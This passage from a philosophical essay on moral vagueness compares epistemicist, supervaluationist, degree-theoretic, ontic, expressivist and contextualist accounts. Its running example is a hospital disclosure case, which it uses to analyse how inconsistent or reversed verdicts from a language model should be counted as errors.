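The alternatives also have problems. One is to say that moral facts depend on our attitudes, which are vague, but a robust realist cannot accept this. Another is to attribute the vagueness to descriptive words, as when it is unclear whether an embryo is a "person". That requires explaining why the meaning of "person" should affect the meaning of "permissible". It would if moral words were synonymous with descriptive phrases, or if permissibility depended on the wording of a law or an imagined social contract.

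A simpler proposal is that our conventions never settled whether "permissible" applies in borderline cases. Dougherty doubts that this is the whole problem. If you learn that the conventions for "red" don't settle whether a reddish-orange patch counts as red, you have nothing left to worry about. The hospital could learn the same thing about "permissible" and still not know what to do with the record. Such theories also imply that several slightly different sets of acts have an equal claim to be the permissible ones.

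### Can moral facts be unknowable?

Schoenfield, who concludes that robust realists must locate moral vagueness in the world itself, objects that epistemicism would let linguists settle moral questions. She imagines a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple, who are expert philosophers of language, study the data and conclude that the abortion is permissible. This seems an absurd way to resolve their doubts.

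Hawthorne replies that the objection misunderstands Williamson, who holds that the cut-off depends on use, but that humans don't know exactly how. The folders would therefore not reveal the cut-off. Even if the couple learned which property "permissible" refers to, they might still not know whether this abortion has it.

Other critics object to the very idea of unknowable moral facts. Dougherty notes that some philosophers think moral facts must be able to guide action, which a fact cannot do if nobody can know it. Constantinescu argues that a moral reason must be able to justify an act in a way that the agent could come to know if she had the best possible powers of reasoning.

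Hawthorne's main answer is the proof about the father in the park. Anyone who denies that there are unknowable moral truths must reject one of its obvious premises or a standard rule of logic, and neither critic offers a replacement logic. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't end the dispute because, as Hawthorne acknowledges, some philosophers give up classical logic to keep moral truths knowable.

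His other answer, which does not depend on logic, is that a fact nobody can know may still influence what people do. The ethicist cannot know whether 40 people are enough, but she can think it fairly likely, worry that they are not, and take precautions, such as removing the patient's name from the record.

Constantinescu also thinks it unjust to praise one person and blame another when their acts barely differ. If the cut-off is 38, a hospital that discloses the record to spare 37 people acts wrongly, while one that discloses it to spare 38 acts permissibly. Hawthorne replies that people whose acts barely differ need not deserve very different treatment. The hospital that spares 38 does something that, for all it knows, is wrong. The hospital that spares 37 doesn't know it is acting wrongly, which is less bad than knowingly doing wrong.

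### What could put the line there?

Hawthorne's reply to Schoenfield makes the cut-off depend on how we use words, in a way that nobody can trace. Wright thinks this is the most basic weakness of epistemicism. What in our attitudes, intentions or habits could make "tall" begin at exactly one height, and not a tiny fraction of an inch higher or lower? Nobody has a complete theory of how words refer, but Wright complains that epistemicists cannot even sketch how words get such exact boundaries.

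Epistemicists may point out that people could talk about water without knowing what it was made of. Wright replies that speakers intended the word "water" to leave room for discoveries about the substance's nature. But if you ask someone to stand "roughly here", you do not intend to pick out an area with exact edges that investigators might later find.

He also describes a hiring committee that agrees to interview Jones and to interview nobody without a PhD, then adjourns. It seems natural to say that the committee has left open whether to interview Dr Smith. Williamson discusses a similar example, a made-up word, "dommal", that applies to all dogs and to nothing that isn't a mammal. He accepts the surprising conclusion that cats are not dommals, even though the rules for the word never mention them.

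Wright also finds gaps in Williamson's explanation of our ignorance. A narrow margin for error explains why nobody can know that 37 people are too few and 38 enough, but not why nobody can know that the line *isn't* between 43 and 44. A ten-person margin would explain this, since a small change in how people use the word could then have put the cut-off at 44. But epistemicists would need a reason to believe that the margin is so wide.

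Williamson's margin leaves another gap, according to Wright. It explains why our usual ways of judging fail near the line, but not why we have no more precise method for "permissible", as we do for length. In a row of canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last, nobody can tell by eye which is the last one under six feet, but we can find out with a tape measure.

A robust realist could appeal to a moral magnet to answer the question about reference. But she would then need a bold claim about the structure of the world and could no longer use semantic plasticity to explain why the line is hidden. Rejecting epistemicism isn't easy either. MacFarlane (2019) observes in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that rival theories that abandon classical logic also end up with boundaries that nobody can know. He thinks critics need both an argument against such boundaries and a workable theory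 of meaning that avoids them.

### Counting the errors

Suppose epistemicism is true, and a language model answers the 40-person question once each way. If "permissible" means the same thing both times, exactly one verdict is false. The user can be certain that the model has made a mistake but cannot tell which answer is wrong.

The error may be blameless. Two doctors can disagree about 40 people even though neither has misread the case, reasoned carelessly or misunderstood the word. Epistemicists can accept this, as Wright notes, because people with ordinary good judgement cannot detect the truth so close to the line. This excuse applies less well to a language model if its verdict came from a nearly even random draw. A user who learned of the draw would have reason to distrust either answer.

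In a reversal, such as permitting disclosure for 18 people and forbidding it for 22, at least one verdict is wrong wherever the true cut-off is. Both verdicts are wrong if the cut-off is anywhere from 19 to 22.

If the two verdicts were swapped, the model would forbid disclosure for 18 people and permit it for 22. Both verdicts would be correct if the cut-off is from 19 to 22, and otherwise exactly one would be false. Wherever the cut-off is, the swapped pair contains no more errors than the reversal, and it may contain two fewer. An epistemicist therefore has a reason to avoid reversals even if she has no idea where the cut-off is. When the model flips on a single case, swapping the verdicts doesn't reduce the number of errors, because one of them is still false.

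If the model's credence, or degree of confidence, that disclosure is permissible is 0.5, always giving the same answer leads to the same expected number of errors as splitting its answers evenly. Suppose 100 hospitals in identical situations each ask it about 40 people. If it answers "permissible" 50 times and "impermissible" 50 times, it makes exactly 50 errors. If it always gives the same answer, it makes either no errors or 100, with equal probability, so the expected number is also 50.

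If the model has a credence of 0.6 that disclosure is permissible, answering "permissible" all 100 times has a 60% chance of producing no errors and a 40% chance of producing 100, so the expected number is 40. Suppose the model instead answers in proportion to its credence, with 60 answers of "permissible" and 40 of "impermissible". It then makes 40 errors if disclosure is permissible and 60 if it is not, so the expected number is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48.

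If the credence in the likelier answer is c, always giving that answer leads to 100(1 − c) expected errors in 100 verdicts, while giving each answer with probability equal to its credence leads to 200c(1 − c).

| Credence in the likelier answer | Expected errors if the model sticks to it | Expected errors if the model answers in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 37.5 |
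| 0.9 | 10 | 18 |

Flipping does protect the model from being wrong every time. At a credence of 0.6, answering in proportion never gives more than 60 of the 100 hospitals a wrong answer, while sticking to one answer may mislead all of them. Someone who especially fears that outcome might accept a higher average number of errors to avoid it. But each hospital has a 48% chance of a wrong answer if the model answers in proportion, and only a 40% chance if it sticks to one answer.

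Giving the likelier answer at every number also rules out reversals. If the credences are coherent, the credence that the cut-off is at or below n cannot fall as n rises, so the likelier answer changes only once. However, the share of runs in which a language model answers "permissible" may not be a sensible credence, since it could be 60% merely because of how the user worded the question.

### Withholding a verdict

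The model could also decline to answer. If epistemicism is true, nobody knows whether 40 people are enough. If one should also assert only what one knows, the model shouldn't give either verdict, even the true one. *Epistemicism and semanticism, vagueness and sorites* (Valcarenghi 2024) rejects the premise, shared by epistemicists and many of their opponents, that borderline cases are unknowable. But if the premise is right, more reasoning won't help. Hawthorne similarly says that people have little reason to deliberate for long once they know a case is borderline, because they know they won't discover the answer.

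Whether withholding a verdict is better also depends on how much harm it does. Suppose a wrong verdict does 1 unit of harm and giving no verdict does w units. At a credence of 0.6, the likelier verdict has an expected harm of 0.4, so withholding is better only if w is below 0.4. It may be close to zero for a student discussing medical ethics, but much higher for a hospital that must decide tonight, since keeping the record closed is also a choice. The model could then help the hospital by saying that disclosure is somewhat more likely to be permissible than not, without claiming to know that it is.

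The model would still have to classify some cases as too close to call, and the edges of that borderline region are hidden too. For 46 people, it might answer "permissible" on one run and "too close to call" on the next. Both answers could be true, though, because disclosure could be permissible without anyone being able to know it.

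## If there is no fact about where the line falls

Epistemicists can say that every flip contains a false verdict, but indeterminists deny that anything fully settles where the cut-off is. If nothing settles whether the hospital may disclose the record to spare 20 people, many indeterminists would accept something like the claim that a language model cannot go wrong with a single verdict, whichever it gives. But most of their theories are much stricter about the pair of verdicts the model gives when it changes its answer.

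### Truth on every way of drawing the line

The best-known indeterminist theory is supervaluationism, which *Vagueness, truth and logic* (Fine 1975) defends as an account of vague language. We could make "permissible" exact in several ways without misusing the word, and each such way is called a precisification. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every precisification, superfalse if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. Supervaluationists usually equate truth with supertruth, so an indeterminate sentence is neither true nor false.

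Suppose "permissible" has only three precisifications in the hospital case, with cut-offs at 18, 20 and 22 people. Disclosure is permissible on all three if it would spare 22 or more people, and on none if it would spare 17 or fewer. The cases from 18 to 21 are borderline. Suppose also that a language model permits disclosure for 19 people and forbids it for 21.

| Cut-off | "Permissible for 19" | "Impermissible for 21" | Both together |
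|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | true | false | false |
| 20 | false | false | false |
| 22 | false | true | false |

Each verdict is true on one precisification, so neither is determinately wrong. But no precisification makes both true, so the reversal is determinately wrong. If the model had instead forbidden disclosure for 19 people and permitted it for 21, both verdicts would have been true with the cut-off at 20, so the pair would have been only indeterminate.

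Supervaluationism doesn't excuse a flip on a single case either. "Permissible for 20" is true if the cut-off is 18 or 20, and "impermissible for 20" is true if it is 22, so exactly one of the two verdicts is false on every precisification. The epistemicist agrees that exactly one is false, but she thinks there is a fact about which one.

Fine adopted this approach because of penumbral connections, the logical ties between borderline statements. If a patch of colour is on the border between pink and red, "it is pink" and "it is red" are both indeterminate, but "it is pink and it is red" is false, since nothing can be both. Fine first considers extending ordinary truth tables, in which the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts. Such a table cannot give the right answer here, because it would have to give the same value to "it is pink and it is pink", which also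 has two indeterminate parts but is not false.

In the hospital case, the penumbral connection rests partly on a moral assumption. We exclude a precisification that permits disclosure for 19 people and forbids it for 21 because we think sparing two more people never counts against disclosure. Someone who disagrees may be making a moral mistake without misusing the word "permissible". So supervaluationism shows how monotonicity can hold between two cases even when both are borderline, but it does not prove monotonicity.

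The theory also has an answer to the sorites argument. The step "if disclosure is impermissible for 19 people, it is impermissible for 20" is false with the cut-off at 20 and true with the other two cut-offs, so it is not determinately false, and neither is any other step. But the claim that *all* the steps are true is false on every precisification, because each precisification has a cut-off.

An awkward consequence of supervaluationism is that some number is the smallest for which disclosure is permissible, although no particular number is determinately the smallest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supervaluationists deny that this amounts to a sharp boundary, because a sharp boundary would require it to be true of some particular number that the line falls there. Critics find it hard to believe that "there is such a number" can be true when no statement of the form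 "it is this number" is true.

A supervaluationist also has to answer Williamson's argument that calling a sentence "neither true nor false" leads to a contradiction. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, keeps the precisifications but does not equate truth with supertruth. On his version, "permissible for 20" is either true or false, but it is indeterminate which. The reversal is still false on every precisification.

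### Degrees of truth

Other indeterminists think that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. If John is balder than Jo, "John is bald" is truer than "Jo is bald". Suppose that "disclosure is permissible" is true to degree 0.4 for 19 people, 0.5 for 20 and 0.6 for 21. Then "disclosure is impermissible" is true to degree 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively.

This approach explains well why the steps of the sorites argument seem true. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of full truth only by as much as its second part is less true than its first. "If disclosure is impermissible for 19 people, it is impermissible for 20" is true to degree 0.9 if its first part is true to degree 0.6 and its second to degree 0.5. Each step is nearly true, but the small losses add up over the series.

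The usual rule for "and" is that a conjunction has the lower of its two parts' degrees of truth. In the reversal, "permissible for 19" and "impermissible for 21" are each true to degree 0.4, so their conjunction is too. Since the pair is as true as either verdict alone, this logic gives no grounds for condemning it. "Permissible for 20" and "impermissible for 20" are together true to degree 0.5, the same as "permissible for 20" said twice. The philosopher Hans Kamp objected in 1975 that such logics do not distinguish a contradiction from a repetition.

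The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed degrees that behave like probabilities. To find the degree of "A and B", multiply the degree of A by the degree that B has on the supposition that A holds. If we suppose that 19 people are enough, the claim that 21 are too few has degree 0. The reversal therefore has degree 0.4 × 0 = 0. The two theories give the four possible pairs of verdicts these values:

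| Verdict for 19 | Verdict for 21 | Lower-value rule | Edgington's degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | Permissible | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Impermissible | Impermissible | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Impermissible | Permissible | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Permissible | Impermissible | 0.4 | 0 |

Edgington's values add up to 1 because exactly one of the four pairs must be right. We get the same values by weighting the possible cut-offs, with a total of 0.4 for those at 19 or below, 0.2 for 20 and 21 together, and 0.4 for those above 21. This is close to a view Gamester discusses, that a sentence's degree of truth is the share of precisifications that make it true.

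The choice of theory would affect how a developer scores a language model. Suppose she gives each pair of answers a score equal to its degree of truth. Under the lower-value rule, a model that permits disclosure for 19 people and forbids it for 21 gets the same score as one that permits both, so she would have no reason to train the model to avoid such reversals. With Edgington's degrees, that reversal is the only pair that scores zero.

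A defender of the lower-value rule can point out that "if disclosure is permissible for 19 people, it is permissible for 21" has degree 1 under Łukasiewicz's rule, because the second part is truer than the first. A model that reverses therefore violates a completely true conditional. This gives her a reason to object to reversals, but it is an odd one, because the conditional is completely true even though the statement describing a counterexample to it is true to degree 0.4.

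She could also change the rule for "and". Some fuzzy logics add the two degrees and subtract 1, counting anything below 0 as 0. The reversal then gets 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, which counts as 0. But "permissible for 21 and permissible for 21" gets 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so joining a statement to itself lowers its degree of truth from 0.6 to 0.2. Edgington's approach avoids both problems.

All degree theories still have to explain what a degree of truth is and why 0.4 is the right number for 19 people. A language model's response curve doesn't supply either explanation, for the same reason it may not supply a sensible credence.

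### Could the vagueness be in the world?

Supervaluationists usually attribute vagueness to language, and say that our use of "permissible" has never selected one precisification over the rest. Schoenfield argues that this explanation is not enough for a robust moral realist, who thinks that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world. She uses Elizabeth Barnes's test, by which vagueness is ontic, or in the world itself, if it would remain even for omniscient speakers of a perfect language. A perfect language has all and only the words needed to describe completely how things fundamentally are.

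Her argument proceeds by elimination:

1. Robust moral realism is true, so a perfect language contains moral words.
2. Some acts are borderline cases of "permissible".
3. This vagueness is due to our language, our ignorance or the world.
4. It is not due to our language alone.
5. It is not due to our ignorance.
6. Therefore, it is due at least partly to the world.

Schoenfield defends premise 4 with an imaginary community called Liberal. Its members use "permissible" as we do, except that they readily apply it to a father's looking away from his child for 50 seconds, which we, by assumption, call impermissible. If they speak truly, small changes in usage change what the word refers to. On this view, which Schoenfield calls "shifty", we and the Liberals only seem to disagree, and survey data could settle the couple's question about abortion.

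If the Liberals speak falsely, the view is "rigid", and the realist must explain why "permissible" keeps its reference when "red" and "bald" would not. A single moral magnet with an exact boundary would explain this but would leave no vagueness. The realist could instead say that several properties attract the word equally, with cut-offs at every second from 30 to 40. If usage can narrow these properties down, the view is shifty. If it can't, the word would stay vague even among speakers who agreed about every case, and Schoenfield concludes that "permissible" would be vague in a perfect language too.

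She considers another explanation of rigidity, based on the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's theory that a moral word's role in practical reasoning fixes what it refers to. "Better", for example, refers to whatever relation makes it correct to prefer one act to another. Small changes in usage would not affect which relation that is. But on this theory, it must be indeterminate in a sorites series which relation makes the preferences correct, and a perfect language would not remove that indeterminacy.

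To support premise 5, Schoenfield argues that the main accounts of vagueness as ignorance don't suit moral realism. Williamson's requires a shifty view. On Roy Sorensen's, borderline truths are unknowable because nothing in the world makes them true. His explanation of why this prevents knowledge relies on the causal contact through which we learn contingent truths, but realists don't think we learn moral truths that way. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor have some sympathy for a third account, on which a kind of lottery determines what a vague word refers to. Schoenfield asks why the result of a lottery should motivate anyone to do or avoid anything.

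Schoenfield admits that premise 3 may leave something out, such as a combination of language and ignorance. Hawthorne challenges her case against shifty views, replying that survey data would not reveal the cut-off. A supervaluationist can add that if the abortion is a borderline case, complete data would show only that it is borderline. But Schoenfield's couple learn that their case was clear all along, and it still seems strange that they could learn this from a survey. Wen accepts a shifty view and combines it with supervaluationism and a minimal form of moral realism. This may help a modest realist, but not the robust realist Schoenfield has in mind.

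Schoenfield's case against rigid views seems weaker. If eleven exact properties are equally fundamental, a perfect language could have a separate word for each, from "permissible-30" to "permissible-40". Omniscient speakers could then describe every case without any vagueness. Schoenfield is right that more agreement would not make our own word exact, but a perfect language need not contain our word. However, a realist who replies this way would have to accept eleven equally fundamental kinds of permissibility, and the father would have no guidance on which one to follow.

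Schoenfield accepts that someone who finds vagueness in the world incredible may use her argument to reject robust realism instead. Sud's *Vague Naturalness as Ersatz Metaphysical Vagueness* describes the general pattern, in which philosophers argue that three claims are inconsistent: it is vague which things have a certain property, the property is perfectly natural, and there is no vagueness in the world.

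If Schoenfield's conclusion is right, even an omniscient adviser with a perfect vocabulary could not find a settled answer for 20 people, and neither could a better-informed language model. But a verdict that 19 people are enough and 21 are too few would still be unjustified, because there is nowhere to draw the line that would make both parts true.

### When inquiry cannot settle the question

Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses a practical attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a moral property. They therefore cannot easily explain moral vagueness by saying that the world or a word's reference is unsettled. Baima (2014), in *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism*, argues that expressivists lack the resources to account for moral vagueness.

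Gamester answers by asking what someone thinks when she judges a moral matter indeterminate, rather than what moral indeterminacy is. On his account, she thinks that the non-moral facts warrant neither verdict, given the correct moral principles. In the father's case, for example, no further fact about the park or the child would warrant a verdict.

Gamester then offers a theory of when such judgements are right. A person's verdict is stable if she would keep it through every further change she regarded as an improvement in her moral outlook. A moral claim is determinately true if and only if, for every reasonable inquirer, it is the only stable verdict that inquiry could in principle lead her to. The matter is indeterminate when neither the claim nor its negation meets this condition. For example, inquirers might never reach a stable verdict on the case of 20 people, or one might settle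 permanently on "permissible" and another on "impermissible".

The second possibility makes a lot depend on who counts as reasonable. Suppose an absolutist about confidentiality would never permit disclosure, however much she improved her outlook by her own standards. If she is reasonable, disclosure is not determinately permissible even to spare a thousand people. Gamester replies to such worries that we can narrow the range of reasonable outlooks. But then the size of the borderline region depends on a moral judgement about which outlooks to include.

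Reversals can still be mistakes under this theory. Reasonable inquirers who never settle whether 19 people are enough could all come to accept, and keep accepting, that if 19 are enough, so are 21. Gamester also shows how an expressivist can reconstruct supervaluationism by admitting every way of drawing the line that is consistent with both the clear cases and the penumbral connections.

A language model's flips don't show that a question resists inquiry in Gamester's sense. He is concerned with verdicts that change, or are never reached, as someone's outlook improves. When a random draw produces "permissible" on one run and "impermissible" on the next, the change doesn't come from an improved outlook.

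### Why speakers withhold yes and no

Many people won't want to say yes or no when asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". Dorr argues that this reluctance has nothing to do with ignorance. He imagines two people who explore a jungle separately and can make only two sounds, a hoot and a yelp, one of which they make on finding a fruit tree. The other person takes a hoot as evidence of more fruit and a yelp as evidence of less, without associating either sound with an exact number. Someone who finds a tree with a middling amount of fruit must still choose a sound, or the other person won't learn about the tree.

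Now suppose the other person can see when his partner has found a tree, but not how much fruit it has. She can stay silent when either sound would mislead him. He comes to expect this, so he takes her silence to mean that the tree is middling. When she finds a tree with 65 fruit, she stays silent even though she knows exactly how many there are.

The same is true of the glass. If the speaker can see that it is between 60% and 70% full, a bare "yes" would lead a listener who can't see it to expect a fuller glass, and a bare "no" would lead him to expect an emptier one. "I don't know" would also mislead him, because it suggests that the speaker can't see the glass well. But if he had asked whether the glass was at least 65% full, "I don't know" would have been the right answer.

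Dorr's explanation fits the hospital case less well, because the hospital already knows that 20 people are at risk and cannot be misled about the number. He discusses a similar problem with exams, where the examiner already knows the answer. He says the examiner judges the candidate by how she would use the word if she really were informing someone. An unqualified "permissible" could still mislead the hospital into thinking that the reasons for disclosure are clearly strong enough, when the reasons for and against are nearly balanced. The hospital might then stop looking for a less harmful option.

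Dorr suggests that the conventions of a language require us to assert only what is true on every precisification. In the case of 20 people, "Disclosure is permissible" and "Disclosure is impermissible" both break this rule. "Disclosure is either permissible or impermissible" follows it, but Dorr thinks we avoid such sentences because they prompt listeners to ask which it is.

He also considers a more permissive rule, under which the conventions allow a sentence that is true on at least one precisification. He is tentatively inclined to accept this rule for ordinary vague words, because "Yes, it's about two-thirds full" and "No, it's about two-thirds full" both sound more or less acceptable. But he adds that a speaker is not allowed to assert both together. She might not even be free to give one and then the other, because her first answer can change the context. Under this rule, a flip within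 one conversation may be a fault even though either answer would be acceptable alone.

The theories therefore differ about whether one may assert a bare "permissible" for 20 people:

| View | Is a bare "permissible" assertable? |
|---|---|
| Supervaluationism that equates truth with supertruth | No, if one should assert only what is true |
| Dorr's strict rule | No, because it is false with the cut-off at 22 |
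| Dorr's permissive rule | Yes, as far as the conventions go, but it may mislead |
| Degree theory that requires full truth | No, because its degree is only 0.5 |
| Degree theory that accepts 0.5 | Yes, and so is a bare "impermissible" |
| Schoenfield's ontic vagueness | No, if one should assert only what is determinately true |
| Gamester's expressivism | The facts do not warrant it, but it may be an allowable judgement call |

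Schoenfield doesn't propose a rule of assertion, so the one in the table is an addition to her view. It also isn't obvious that assertion requires truth. Braun and Sider hold in *Vague, So Untrue* that vague sentences are untrue. If they are right, a ban on untrue assertions would rule out almost everything we say.

If a bare verdict is not assertable, a model that confidently gives one on each of two runs makes two improper assertions, even though neither verdict is determinately false. This is so whether it says "permissible" both times or switches to "impermissible" on the second run. Setting the temperature to zero might remove the contradiction, but both assertions would still be improper. The model could avoid the problem by saying that 20 people is a borderline case and describing the reasons on each side.

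### The edges of the borderline region

To give such an answer, the model must decide which cases are borderline. In the example with three precisifications, the borderline cases run from exactly 18 people to exactly 21. These exact boundaries are no more believable than an exact cut-off between permissible and impermissible. The term "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

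A supervaluationist can say that it is unclear which precisifications are admissible. Suppose it is unclear whether anyone could properly place the cut-off as low as 18. If 18, 20 and 22 are all admissible, the verdict "permissible for 19" is indeterminate. If only 20 and 22 are admissible, the verdict is false on every precisification and therefore determinately wrong. So it can be unclear whether a single verdict is a determinate mistake.

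Adding categories such as "borderline borderline" only creates more boundaries, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no finite number of divisions seems adequate. Degree theories replace the categories with a smooth scale, but they still need an exact number at which "permissible" first becomes completely true. Michael Tye responds by using vague language in the theory itself. Mark Sainsbury rejects boundaries altogether, and compares falling under a vague term to being drawn towards a magnetic pole rather than fitting into a pigeonhole. In *The possibility of vagueness*, Fine (2017) moves away from his earlier supervaluationism and treats vagueness as a feature of a range of cases, not of a single one.

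A language model that can decline to give a verdict may still vary near the edges of the borderline range, answering "permissible" for 22 people on one run and "borderline" on the next. An epistemicist can accept both answers as true, but a supervaluationist who equates truth with supertruth cannot, because "permissible" is not supertrue in a borderline case. Still, if it is unclear whether 22 is a borderline case, neither answer is clearly a mistake. The two answers also give the hospital less conflicting advice than "permissible" and "impermissible" would.

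Higher-order vagueness does not affect reversals in this way. No admissible cut-off permits disclosure for 19 people and forbids it for 21, whether the admissible cut-offs are 18, 20 and 22, only 20 and 22, or every number from 10 to 60. Someone testing a language model can therefore count its reversals without deciding where the borderline region begins and ends.

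## If competent judges may draw the line in different places

On most indeterminist theories, a bare "permissible" for 20 people is at best not determinately wrong. But some philosophers of language hold that a competent speaker may classify a borderline case either way, and differently on different occasions. If they are right, and their view applies to "permissible" as well as to words like "blue", a language model that calls disclosure permissible on one run and impermissible on the next may not have made a mistake.

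### Several permissible stopping places

Diana Raffman defends the multiple range theory of vagueness in her 2014 book *Unruly Words*. Åkerman explains in *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words* that a range of application is, roughly, the set of values a word covers on one way of using it, such as a stretch of shades for "blue". A precise word has only one range, while a vague word has many, even once we fix the comparison class and any other context that affects its use. Suppose that in the hospital case "permissible" may start at 18, 20 or 22 people. Then one ethicist can start at 18 and another at 22 without either misusing the word, and the first can switch to 22 next week.

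These ranges resemble the supervaluationist's precisifications, but Raffman does not require a true sentence to be true on all of them. For her, truth relative to one competent way of applying the word is just ordinary truth. "Permissible for 20" is true relative to the ranges that start at 18 and at 20, and its denial is true relative to the range that starts at 22. Both verdicts in a flip can therefore be true, each relative to some range.

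Åkerman doubts that this amounts to an account of truth for vague language. Neither the meaning of a vague word nor the facts about its use select a single range, however specific the context. Raffman also denies that a speaker's own choice draws a boundary, even for that speaker at that moment. So when an ethicist calls disclosure for 20 people permissible, her statement is true relative to some ranges and false relative to others. The hospital wanted to know whether it may disclose the record, and learning that disclosure is permissible on two ranges but not on the third doesn't answer that question.

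The theory deals with the sorites paradox more easily. In a series of 30 patches from blue to green, every range for "blue" has a last patch, so on every range it is false that the patch after a blue one is always blue. A speaker must stop calling the patches blue somewhere, but is permitted, not required, to stop at that last patch. Raffman thinks we find the paradox tempting partly because we confuse being arbitrary with being impermissible. Calling one patch blue and the next one not is arbitrary, but the paradox needs the stronger claim that it is impermissible. Deontologists can use the same distinction to answer Ellis and Alexander's charge of arbitrariness, since setting the threshold at 20 people instead of 21 may be arbitrary and still be permissible.

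If there were exactly three ranges, permissible choice would have exact limits. Raffman therefore adds that the phrase "range of application" has several ranges too, and so on without end. Competent speakers may then also differ on whether someone may start at 17.

On Raffman's theory, judges who may draw the line in different places must still use the same range from the premises of an argument to its conclusion, because an argument is valid if it preserves truth relative to any given range. In the hospital example, every range includes all the numbers above its starting point, so anyone who reasons from "permissible for 18" must accept "permissible for 22".

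### A line that moves

Raffman has speakers choose among fixed ranges, whereas on contextualist theories the line itself moves. Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, argues that what a vague word applies to changes during a conversation, even when the comparison class stays the same. In some cases a competent speaker can either apply the word or decline to, without misusing it or getting the facts wrong. Borderline cases are those where the word's meaning and the non-linguistic facts determine neither that it applies nor that it doesn't (*Review of Stewart Shapiro, Vagueness in Context*, 2009). If an ethics committee agrees that 20 people are enough, its agreement could settle the matter for the rest of that meeting, and another committee could settle it the other way.

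Graff (2000, later Delia Graff Fara), in *Shifting Sands*, traces the movement to people's interests. She considers the phrase "enough grains of coffee for Smith's purposes". If Smith wants a drink to wake him up, it seems absurd that one grain fewer could leave him without enough. If he wants to tip a finely calibrated balance with a stack of quarters on the other pan, it doesn't seem absurd. The phrase is the same in both cases, so whether one grain seems to matter must depend on Smith's purpose. Graff proposes that the truth of a vague sentence depends on our interests, and that vagueness in language comes from vagueness in those interests.

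The hospital's question, whether 20 people are enough to justify disclosure, has the same form. If the hospital needed 20 healthy nurses to keep a ward open, 20 could be enough and 19 too few. But moral justification usually has no such exact target.

An interest-relative account can also explain why nobody finds the line by looking for it. A judge who compares 19 people with 20 usually has an interest in treating such similar cases alike. If that interest helps determine where the line is, the line will not fall between 19 and 20 while she is comparing them, though it may fall there at other times.

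### Answering case by case

In a forced march through the hospital cases, a competent ethicist has to switch to "permissible" somewhere, say at 20 people. She then seems to have treated one extra person as decisive.

All three accounts allow her to switch and also to revise her verdict on the neighbouring case. If the questioner goes back a step, she can say that 19 people are enough too. On Raffman's theory, she now applies "permissible" in a way that covers both cases. On Shapiro's, her new answer can change what the word applies to in the conversation. On Graff's, her interest in treating the two cases alike can put both on the same side of the line. She has given opposite verdicts on 19 in one conversation, which the single-cut-off model rules out, but she has never held at the same time that 19 people are too few and that 20 are enough.

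Her switching point may also depend on the direction of the march, an effect called hysteresis. In one form of it, her initial answer persists for longer than it otherwise would. In the reverse form, called enhanced contrast or negative hysteresis, she gives it up sooner. With invented numbers, the effects look like this:

| | Asked from 1 upwards | Asked from 1,000 downwards | Cases that get both verdicts |
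|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | permits from 20 | permits down to 20 | none |
| Persistence | permits from 25 | permits down to 16 | 16 to 24 |
| Enhanced contrast | permits from 16 | permits down to 25 | 16 to 24 |

Each march is monotone on its own, but the two together may not be. If her initial answer persists, she forbids disclosure for 22 people on the way up and permits it for 18 on the way down. With enhanced contrast, she permits it for 18 on the way up and forbids it for 22 on the way down. In both cases, the full transcript contains a reversal. But if she withdraws her earlier answers as she goes, the verdicts she still stands by are monotone, and the permissive accounts can require monotonicity only of those.

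### Experiments on blue patches and withered leaves

Raffman ran an experiment with Angela Brown and Del Lindsey, psychologists of colour vision at Ohio State University. Participants saw patches running from a clear blue to a clear green and classified each as blue, green or borderline. According to *Out of the blue*, U of T Mississauga's report of one of Raffman's lectures, the experimenters waited until a participant switched from "blue" to "green" and then showed the previous patch again. Participants now called it green, although they had called it blue a few seconds before. The permissive accounts allow a competent answerer to do this in a forced march.

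The order of the patches also affected where people switched. Égré, in *Soritical Series and Fisher Series*, reports that people switched from "blue" to "green" at a significantly different point than from "green" to "blue". Raffman (2017), in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, stresses that neither the patches nor the lighting changed, and describes both persistence and enhanced contrast in the data.

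Égré asks why people would stick with their initial answer. They may be unsure where the boundary is and repeat their answer to be safe. Or the middle shades may contain cues for both colours, and people may rely on the cues for the colour they started from until the opposing cues become too strong. He favours the second explanation and supports it with 15 drawings by the psychologist G. Fisher, which change gradually from a man's face into a girl holding a mirror. Of Fisher's 200 participants, 29 saw the girl first on the first card, and 7 still saw the man first on the last. The seventh card came closest to an even split. Égré admits that a single shade doesn't seem to alternate between two colours the way an ambiguous drawing does between two pictures. The hospital case may be more like the drawings, because there are strong reasons on both sides, and attention to the patient's trust or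 to the people's health could decide the verdict.

Later research did not find the persistence that Égré was trying to explain. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* reports two studies that looked for it in series from green to blue and from yellow to orange. They mainly found enhanced contrast. This is compatible with Raffman's result about the previous patch, since someone can switch early and then keep the new answer when she goes back a step. But it is evidence against any general rule that people keep the category they started with.

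Huang (2012), in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, tested whether smaller steps make people more reluctant to stop applying a word, as tolerance would suggest. Forty native English speakers at the University of Cambridge, 20 for each version of the questionnaire, did tasks such as picking out the withered leaves from a set of seven. Each set had three clear cases, a borderline case and three clear non-cases, all visible at once in random order. The steps between neighbouring items were twice as large in one version as in the other. Averaged over six vague descriptions, participants selected the items at these rates:

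| Item | Larger steps | Smaller steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clearest case | 93% | 95% |
| Second clearest | 91% | 88% |
| Third clearest | 76% | 61% |
| Borderline case | 29% | 38% |
| Each clear non-case | under 7% | under 7% |

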